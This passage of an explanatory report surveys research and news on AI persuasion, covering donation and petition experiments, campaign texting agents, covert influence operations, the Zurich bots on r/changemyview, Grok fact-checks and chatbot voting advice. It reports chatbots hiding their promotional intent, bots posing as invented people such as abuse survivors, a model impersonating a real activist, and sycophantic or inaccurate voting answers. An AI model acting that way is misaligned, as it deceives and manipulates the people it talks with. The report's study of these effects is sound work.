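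Similarly, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition, but not on signing. AI's use of many factual claims therefore doesn't seem to explain why people signed, though it explained changes in opinion well.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of effect across all the conditions in each experiment. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on so few points. By a standard calculation, the 95 percent intervals are about −0.5 to 0.55 and about −0.6 to 0.8, so the effects could be unrelated or fairly closely related. The factual prompt's poor result on signing is better evidence that the two effects can diverge.

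One reason may be that the conversations affected support and signing in different groups. In an exploratory analysis, support rose mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Political scientists call the second effect mobilization. Someone who already wants to protect trees and signs a petition to do so is acting on her values, even if she wouldn't have signed without the chatbot. A persuasion tool could therefore change political outcomes without changing anyone's values.

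The result does not quite contradict Burtell and Woodside, who meant attitudes in Hovland's sense. Support for a petition on a seven-point scale is closer to what Hovland called an opinion.

### Giving money to charity

The fourth experiment in the expert study, which compared AI with skilled human persuaders, used donations to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

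| | Increase in average donation over the control group | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

AI led the canvassers by 14.7 pence of the £1 bonus. It persuaded more people to give something, by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers were asking for a much smaller commitment than they normally do, since their usual donors had given an average of about £36. They also had to make their case by typing.

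About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new donation. The difference between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so AI could still have had a small advantage, but not one close to the original 14.7 points.

The effect faded, which suggests that AI did not make people more generous toward the charity in the long term. But the charity keeps the money from the first donation, and a signature on a petition still counts after the signer loses interest. Someone who wants a particular action on a particular day, such as a vote, doesn't need the effect to last. Kokotajlo's argument about ideologies that keep their members depends much more on lasting change.

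### Steering people toward a product

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what people choose when the persuader has a commercial interest. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalog. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the rest.

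| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

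The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed no bias scored zero. Active persuasion had a much larger effect than prominent placement, and the apparent benefit of the warning and labels could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still far more persuasive than the search engine.

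People often have only a weak preference between two books they haven't read, so changing their choice is much easier than changing a value. This study is useful for judging Wei Dai's fear because it let participants reconsider. They could first keep the book or exchange it for $1. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and what the chatbot had been trying to do, and let everyone decide again.

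Between 30 and 39 percent initially kept their book, with no clear difference between conditions. After the disclosure, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. In the chatbot groups, this was a net drop of roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. Most people stood by their choice, but Salvi and colleagues offered them only a dollar in exchange, and some might have preferred to choose another book.

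### A test for a hijacked value

A persuader has hijacked someone's value only if the change meets three conditions:

- It lasts for months without the persuader having to renew it.
- It is general, so it affects her judgments and actions in cases the persuader never mentioned.
- She would reject it on reflection, once she knew who had chosen the conclusion, how they had persuaded her and what they had left out.

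Any real change in values, including a welcome one, meets the first two conditions. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse may stop eating meat for life and come to care about other animals too. This change is not hijacking if she would still endorse it after hearing the best case against it.

None of these experiments has shown a change that meets all three conditions. Lyu and colleagues came closest to meeting the first two, but they followed people for only two weeks and found only indirect evidence of effects beyond the original dilemmas. Salvi and colleagues came closest to meeting the third, with a choice of book. After a correction, people in the conspiracy experiments also gave up what a misleading chatbot had told them, but those were beliefs about facts.

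The third condition is hard to test because a successful hijacking could change the standards a person uses when she reflects. If asked, the people in Kokotajlo's paperclip story would say they endorsed their new value, as would someone who had changed for good reasons. Researchers could ask people in advance which kinds of influence they would object to, then check the persuader's methods against their answers. But people can also improve their standards, so an earlier objection isn't always right.

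A more direct experiment would randomly assign people to use one of two assistants for several months, one of which subtly favored a particular value. Researchers would test them on new dilemmas and real choices, then again several months later. They would then show everyone the assistant's instructions and the best opposing arguments, and ask whether they wanted to keep any change in their views.

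Nobody in these studies has tried to hijack people's values, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it can't be done. The experiment would also be hard to justify, because if it worked, the researchers would have changed what people care about without their agreement. They could avoid this by letting participants choose which value to strengthen, but then the participants would have little reason to reject the result.

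## Persuasion chatbots in election campaigns and covert operations

Campaigns, companies and governments already use AI to persuade people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. During the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used chatbots to text with tens of thousands of voters. Covert operators used language models to create fake news sites, fake journalists and, in one case, a copy of a real activist. The evidence is good on how much material these groups produced, weaker on how many people they reached, and almost nonexistent on whether anyone changed their mind.

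### Texting agents in the 2026 midterms

A texting agent is a chatbot that answers voters' replies to a campaign's text messages. Two of the companies that sell them are Convos and Vector Political. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published on 30 October 2026, describes a process with four steps:

1. The campaign loads material it has approved, such as the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and tells the agent how to engage voters.
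2. The campaign texts a list of voters. A person nearly always writes and sends this first message.
3. When a voter replies, a language model takes over the conversation and answers from the approved material.
4. The transcripts go back to the campaign, which learns what voters care about and can adjust its later messages.

Some campaigns use the agents mainly to listen to voters, while others also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used the agents so that more people would feel heard. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

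An earlier system shows why companies restrict the agents to approved material. In December 2023, a chatbot named Ashley began phoning voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) reported that Ashley described the candidate's positions accurately in a test but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. An agent that sticks to the campaign's own material should invent less, but everything it says is then filtered evidence, selected by the campaign.

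Voters can allow for this if they realize whom the agent works for. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The agent called itself "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate Chris Taylor's record "and why it matters", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Voters could tell from this that they were talking to a machine, but some could still have thought it was neutral. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a rival product that replies in the candidate's own voice and passes sensitive exchanges to staff. Voters who use it know which side the messages come from, but may think the candidate is writing them.

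The agents also rely less on long messages than the most persuasive chatbots in the experiments did. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told KERA News that the long political text was over. His company's agents open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. AI owed much of its lead in the expert study to long, fast replies full of facts. Carroll says the texting agents answer within 30 seconds, so they are still fast, but they may lose much of the advantage that came from length.

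### From texts to votes

CBS News reported that more than 3 million texts had led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 percent. In Wisconsin, texts to more than 1.1 million people drew more than 10,000 replies, or about 0.9 percent.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave KERA News a much higher figure: 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both rates could be right if a typical voter receives four to nine texts, because the lower rate is conversations per text and his is responses per person. His figure might also include requests to stop texting. Both figures come from companies with a service to sell, and they measure how often people reply rather than whether they are persuaded.

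The number of votes that change is

votes changed = texts sent × share that lead to a conversation × share of those people who change their vote

Nobody has measured what share of people change their vote after a conversation with a texting agent. If 2 in 100 did, the 35,000 conversations would have changed 700 votes. If a text cost 3 cents and an AI conversation 5 cents, the total cost would be $91,750.

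| Assumed share who change their vote | Votes changed | Cost per changed vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 175 | $524 |
| 2% | 700 | $131 |
| 5% | 1,750 | $52 |

Whether 700 votes matter depends on how close the race is and how many races they are spread over. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so 700 switches in one race would change it by 1,400. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But 700 votes spread evenly over 50 campaigns come to 14 each. In Wisconsin, a 2 percent rate would have meant about 200 votes in a race that Taylor won easily.

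The 2 percent figure could well be too high, because voters, unlike the paid participants in the experiments, can stop replying at any moment. Santalucia said some people talk to his company's agent for hours, but only 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. At that rate, 3,500 to 7,000 of the 35,000 conversations would have reached ten texts. Many who reply may also have already made up their minds, whether they support the candidate or want to complain.

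Those supporters may still be worth texting. In the petition experiments, AI increased signatures mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. An agent that helps a supporter plan when to vote could add a vote without persuading her of anything. The calculation above leaves out such votes.

### What covert operators produced and whom they reached

A covert influence operation tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI developers can sometimes see one take shape because the operators use the developers' models to plan it and write its content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its model Claude. Anthropic rated eight on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category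 Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a high rating does not mean the content persuaded people.

| Operation | What it produced or built | What Anthropic found about its reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts with pro-Russian talking points | Broadcast on a local FM radio station and carried by local news outlets | Four |
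| One person in Bangladesh supporting the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | Three |
| Operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and testimony for a UN body | Activity on several platforms, with no confirmed effect on policy | Three |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement from real people | Two |
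| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
| Political marketer in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50, written to look spontaneous | No real people reached | One |

The French agency came closest to selling the tool that Wei Dai described. It rewrote the same news story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, and Anthropic concluded that its politics depended on who was paying. The agency could argue for nearly any conclusion in about 20 languages, yet most of its articles attracted little attention. Anthropic stopped the operation before it had built an audience, so it might have done better with more time.

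Most of these operators used Claude to write articles and posts, but one used it to hold conversations. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. Claude then talked politics with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking with an AI-assisted account. The operators also analyzed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts.

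The persuader in this operation had detailed personal data, could converse, and borrowed the trust that people already had in someone they knew. Experiments have mostly studied these features separately or not at all. The expert study tested only strangers, so it is a poor guide to how persuasive a copy of someone the target knows would be. Anthropic did not report whether any of the contacts changed their views. It put the operation in Category Two on a scale of public spread, where a private conversation could rate low even if it had a large effect on a few people.

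OpenAI's reports also describe covert operations whose content drew little attention. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that wrote social media posts against new American data centers. The posts got almost no response, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts*. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a fake think tank whose index of national "sovereignty" made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the think tank attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts promoting the think tank got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

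OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described the exception in October. Russian operators had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that a Polish news story about one school's event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

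AI contributed little to this success, which came from an old-fashioned hoax on some schools. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The politician's response shows that the story reached him, but he may already have held that opinion of Bandera's admirers. OpenAI observed that the fake drew on historical tensions between Poles and Ukrainians.

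### Whether reach or persuasiveness matters more

Operators with very different aims had the same difficulty getting real people to pay attention. Ben Tappin, who worked on the levers study, has argued that exposure matters more than persuasiveness. Brendan Nyhan similarly argues that AI makes political content easy to produce but that persuading people with it is still hard.

In its threat reporting, Anthropic found that operations reached their widest real audiences through radio and television stations, which already had listeners and viewers before anyone used Claude. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. An Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles into about a dozen real outlets. The same operators generated batches of political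 comments that attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

Legal campaigns can buy exposure, but not guarantee attention. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that many voters have begun to ignore political texts and that Apple's phones can filter them out of the main inbox. If the share of texts that lead to a conversation fell by half, the 3 million texts would change 350 votes instead of 700, and each changed vote would cost about $260. The agent would have to become twice as persuasive to make up for the lost replies.

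The main reply to this argument is that AI gets a campaign more for its money by holding conversations cheaply. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 35,000 conversations, the work would take more than 5,800 hours, or about three years for one full-time employee. At $20 an hour, that would add about $117,000 to the $90,000 cost of the texts. At the same 2 percent rate, each changed vote would cost about $295 with paid staff, compared with $131 with AI. AI also lets a small campaign that couldn't staff so many conversations invite everyone on its list to ask questions.

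But a campaign can make that saving only once, because with AI the texts themselves account for 98 percent of the bill, and even free conversations would hardly lower it. To gain more, the campaign has to get more people to reply or persuade more of those who do.

Repeated contact might help with both. Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who gets a text from a Convos campaign can reply to the same number at any time until the election. If a voter asks another question in the final week, the agent could renew an effect that might otherwise fade before election day.

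Small effects can also matter more in politics than they appear to on average, because a campaign can concentrate on the closest races, where a shift too small to notice nationally could decide the result. This helps whichever campaign has the better list of undecided voters, so the advantage still depends partly on whom a campaign can reach.

### What nobody can learn without a control group

Election results are poor evidence of whether the agents worked. Taylor won, as did three Pennsylvania judges whom Defend Our Courts had supported in 2025, but any of them might have won anyway. The same caution applies to losses. Advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and more than 90 percent of that supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Political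 strategists and analysts concluded that the ads didn't sway voters, but the losing candidates might have done even worse without them. Even if the ads' effect were clear, it would be weak evidence about texting agents, because these were ads that people watched.

Transcripts don't reliably show whether a chatbot persuaded a voter. One voter may say she is convinced just to be polite, while another may argue to the end and change her mind a week later, so a campaign cannot easily train a reward model on transcripts alone.

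The effectiveness of covert operations is even harder to judge. Anthropic says it can no longer observe an operation directly once the content is published, and then has to rely on public sources and other companies' data. Operators' own figures and claims can be misleading. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes, but it also let the user choose how many artificial views a politician should receive. The Russian operators in the October report asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents for which they could falsely take credit. These distortions make operations look more effective than they were. But developers can describe only the operations they catch, and an operator who quietly persuades people may be less likely to get caught than one who floods a platform with comments.

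Campaigns could test their agents properly, but texting a random half of a list and comparing how the two halves voted would not detect a small effect. If Defend Our Courts had done this and 200 votes had changed among 1.1 million people, the difference would have been about 0.02 percentage points. Distinguishing that from zero would take nearly 60 million people in each group, around ten times the population of Wisconsin.

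The experiment becomes practical if it starts with the people who reply. A campaign could connect a random half of them to the agent and send the others a link to the campaign's website. With 35,000 replies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' votes would be about plus or minus 1 percentage point. That is precise enough to detect the 2-point effect assumed above, provided nearly everyone answers a survey about how they voted. The campaign could check whether the agent raised turnout without a survey, because American states keep records of who voted.

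## What machine-made arguments do to public discussion

Machine-made arguments can damage a public discussion even if they change nobody's mind, and votes and opinion ratings don't measure that harm. If members of a forum learn that some accounts are covert bots, they may stop believing that the strangers they talk to are real, and then stop talking to them.

A discussion has integrity, in the sense used here, if it meets four conditions that someone could check:

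| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Participants are who they seem to be | Compare what accounts claim about themselves with who runs them |
| Arguments reflect someone's view | Find out whether a person thinks the point is worth making and will answer for it |
| People can change their minds for good reasons | See whether they keep the new view after learning where the argument came from and what it left out |
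| Trust survives | Track whether members keep taking part and how often they accuse each other of being bots |

Anonymous forums can meet all four, because people who use pseudonyms hide their names without claiming anything false. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up her own argument also meets them, since the view is still hers.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich violated at least the first two conditions on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards its writer a "delta".

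Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts joined these discussions without telling anyone. They wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

1. It selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post, personalized replies also used facts about the poster, and "community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
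3. For personalized replies, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed his or her gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the winner in a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes.

AI bots on Reddit used invented identities to make their arguments more convincing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

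Such cases were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that moderators later released. About 43 percent claimed an identity in the first person, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience, while only 4 percent cited formal credentials. A language model has no childhood or job, so any such account of its own life was false, and a fact-checker would have had no record to check it against. The researchers who posted the comments said they had read each one first to make sure it wasn't harmful, so they must have approved these stories.

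The researchers also gave their software false information. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for guessing people's traits said that the users had "provided informed consent", but none of them had.

### What the success rates show

The draft reported how often each kind of comment earned a delta:

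| Kind of comment | Earned a delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI reply | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI reply | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI reply | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comment | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But they randomly assigned posts only among the three kinds of AI reply, and they took the human figure from ordinary comments on the forum, including hasty ones. A fairer comparison is with experienced members who had earned at least 30 deltas. Personalized AI replies did better than 98 percent of these members, though still not on the same posts.

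The analysis also covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the rest were later deleted. If deletions affected all three kinds of reply equally, and no reply to a deleted post would have earned a delta, the rate for personalized replies would fall from 18 to about 8 percent, and the rate for community-aligned replies from 9 to about 4 percent. Both would still be above the human rate, but by much less.

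A delta is a weaker sign of persuasion than it seems. In the draft's example, a poster awards one for bringing up factors he had ignored, which doesn't necessarily mean he now holds the opposite view. Posters had asked for counterarguments, and nobody followed up with them months later. The researchers also couldn't be sure that every poster was human.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of personalization. With about 160 posts for each kind of reply, the 1-point gap between personalized and generic replies has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The result is compatible with the very small gain in the levers study, but also with a large one.

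The case still matters because the posters were there for their own reasons, not as paid participants. According to the draft, no user raised concerns in four months that AI had written the accounts' comments, though some may have suspected it and said nothing. The bots still passed as human in a community whose members come to examine arguments closely, and one small team got them into about 1,500 discussions.

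### Ethics findings and lost trust

According to Swissinfo, a researcher had presented the project to a university ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four tests, the only one involving AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the participants or the moderators.

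The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university, which had given the principal investigator a formal warning, replied that blocking publication was outside its control, and that the study's insights were important and its risks minimal.

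Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee would adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before such experiments.

AI persuasion tools may harm people who never talk to a bot, as well as those who do. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people who take part in a study have to know about its risks, even low ones. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether community members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

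One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if such bots became common. Alexander described the same refusal to be moved by arguments, and it would affect honest members as much as bots. A single comment doesn't show how many people feel that way. The forum's public record would be better evidence, because researchers could compare how often members posted and awarded deltas before and after April 26.

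### How much online text machines write

Nobody knows how many of the arguments people read online are written by machines. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a trained detector to estimate the share of AI-generated text on three platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a later study of Reddit, reports those estimates as roughly 40 percent of contributions on the publishing site Medium and the question site Quora, but only about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts.

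The Reddit figure is hard to tell apart from the detector's mistakes. The detector wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of human-written posts there. If it caught every machine-written one, the true share *s* would satisfy

0.017 × (1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.025

which gives *s* = 0.8 percent. Between January and November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the detector was already flagging about 1.3 percent of Reddit posts. Using that as the error rate raises the estimate to 1.2 percent. On Medium and Quora, where it flagged far more, errors of this size hardly matter.

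The same error rate makes it risky for members to use a detector to expose bots. In a forum with 100,000 posts, 1 percent of them machine-written, a detector that caught all 1,000 would also flag about 1,680 posts written by people. Nearly two thirds of the accusations would be false, and each false one would give a real member a reason to leave.

Even an exact share of AI-written text would not measure the damage, because it would count a person who used a chatbot to fix her grammar the same as a bot that made up a rape. It also would not show where the text appears. The Zurich comments were a tiny fraction of what people wrote on Reddit, but nearly all of them were in different threads, where each could influence the person who started the discussion. The Reddit data also end in July 2024, so the share could be much higher now.

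### Calling Grok into an argument

On X, people openly bring chatbots into political arguments. Any user can tag Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly, usually within minutes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X. That finding comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a study in which Thomas Renault and his colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language posts asking Grok or a rival, Perplexity, for fact-checks between February and September 2025.

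Researchers disagree about what users want from Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classified 169,137 requests from the spring of 2025. About 37 percent were for information, 18 percent were for verification, and 12.5 percent were for Grok's opinion or support in a debate. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that users rarely asked neutral questions and often treated Grok as an arbiter in heated disputes.

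Part of the disagreement may be about how to read a short message such as "Is this true?", which can be a real question or a way of mocking the person who posted the claim. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, and a language model classified 24 percent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Grok's answers can help people who doubt something true as well as people who believe something false. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 percent of the questioned posts true. Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, displayed a note on only 3.3 percent of the posts in the study, and its rules prevent it from displaying a note that confirms a post.

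But users mostly have to trust Grok's answers, because only 30 percent of them named a source or gave a link. In the newer version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9 percent of 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3 percent. Grok therefore agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another professional would have, but this is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the professionals themselves often disagreed.

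A chatbot can settle an argument only if both sides accept its verdict. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 53 percent of the time, and in 14 percent of cases one rated it true and the other false. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok.

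The effect on the wider discussion has probably been small so far. Bobek and colleagues found that the typical Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, so few people besides the person who asked may have read it. About three quarters of users in their sample used Grok only once. Debate accounted for 19 percent of returning users' requests, compared with 10 percent for one-time users. The data cover the first three months after Grok joined X, so they may reflect curiosity more than habit.

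### Asking a chatbot instead of a friend

Some voters now have private conversations with a chatbot that they might once have had with other people. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. According to the Pew Research Center, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. That figure covers any kind of information, not just information about voting.

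Their answers are often wrong on practical matters. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven major chatbots with real voters' questions, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports the results for October 2026:

| Type of question | Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| How to vote | Could make someone miss a deadline, a step or election day | 5.9% |
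| All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions | A clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |

The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through a software connection (API), so some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API with the web version in a separate internal study and found similar results. Independent testers could settle this by asking the version that voters use the same questions.

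A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, but it doesn't favor either candidate unless the errors affect one side's supporters more. Recommending candidates is closer to persuasion. NPR's reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini produced a list of candidates to match the voter's views.

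### Swaying voters without an assigned conclusion

Nobody told these chatbots which candidate to promote, so they are not persuasion tools in this setting. They can still change how people vote in several ways.

The chatbot may strengthen whatever view the user already leans toward. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people can come away more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world." Barnes thought a scenario like this was the most likely. Johnson himself called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". But a user who notices this still can't see what a less agreeable adviser would have said.

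A chatbot's answers also depend on what other people have published. Campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimization. A voter who ignores a campaign's text messages may get the same talking points from a chatbot she considers neutral. *Innovating for the Public Good* found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources when people asked about attacks on a candidate.

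Even an honest summary can favor the candidate with the longer record. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less material on the views of her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and was careful not to guess, so it gave him a much fuller picture of Capito.

Friends' biases are often larger than a chatbot's, but they partly cancel out across many voters. Suppose friends' advice typically tilts a voter by 5 percentage points in a random direction. Across 1 million voters, the average tilt would be around 5/√1,000,000 = 0.005 points. If all of them consulted one chatbot that tilted its users by 1 point in the same direction, the average tilt would be 1 point. Friends tend to share each other's politics, so their biases cancel out less than in this example, but the biases of several competing chatbots would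 also cancel out to some extent if they differed.

Consulting a chatbot instead of another person also leaves other people out of the discussion. ChatGPT may have given Johnson better information than a neighbor could. But if he had talked to a neighbor, the neighbor would have heard why a usual Republican voter leans left on refugees, and either might have changed the other's mind.

### AI that helps a group agree

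AI can also help people talk to each other. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator for small groups. Each member writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents the statement with the best combined ranking, the members criticize it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

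The Habermas Machine chooses among candidates much as the reward-model persuader in the levers study does, but it is designed to find a statement the whole group will accept rather than a reply that moves one listener toward a chosen conclusion. Members know they are dealing with a machine, and they supply the opinions. Still, whoever runs the machine could bias the drafts it starts from, members might mistake the result for an ordinary compromise, and a group can agree on something false.

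A chatbot can bring people's opinions closer together without any group discussion. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of Americans, in which conversations with AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. In the first experiment, polarization fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. Walter's chatbot is a persuasion tool, although many people would welcome its aim. Convergence alone doesn't show that participants had good reasons to change their views, because opinions would also converge if a chatbot misled both sides.

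## Tested defenses and existing rules

Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them, but telling them that it is trying to persuade them cuts the effect by about half. The European Union's chatbot disclosure rule, which took effect in August 2026, requires only the first disclosure.

### Labels that say AI wrote it

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount a message when they know its source. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

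The messages raised support by 9.7 percentage points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label (95 percent interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the effect. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label accepted it, so disbelief doesn't explain this result. Gallegos and colleagues found one exception among older participants, who moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

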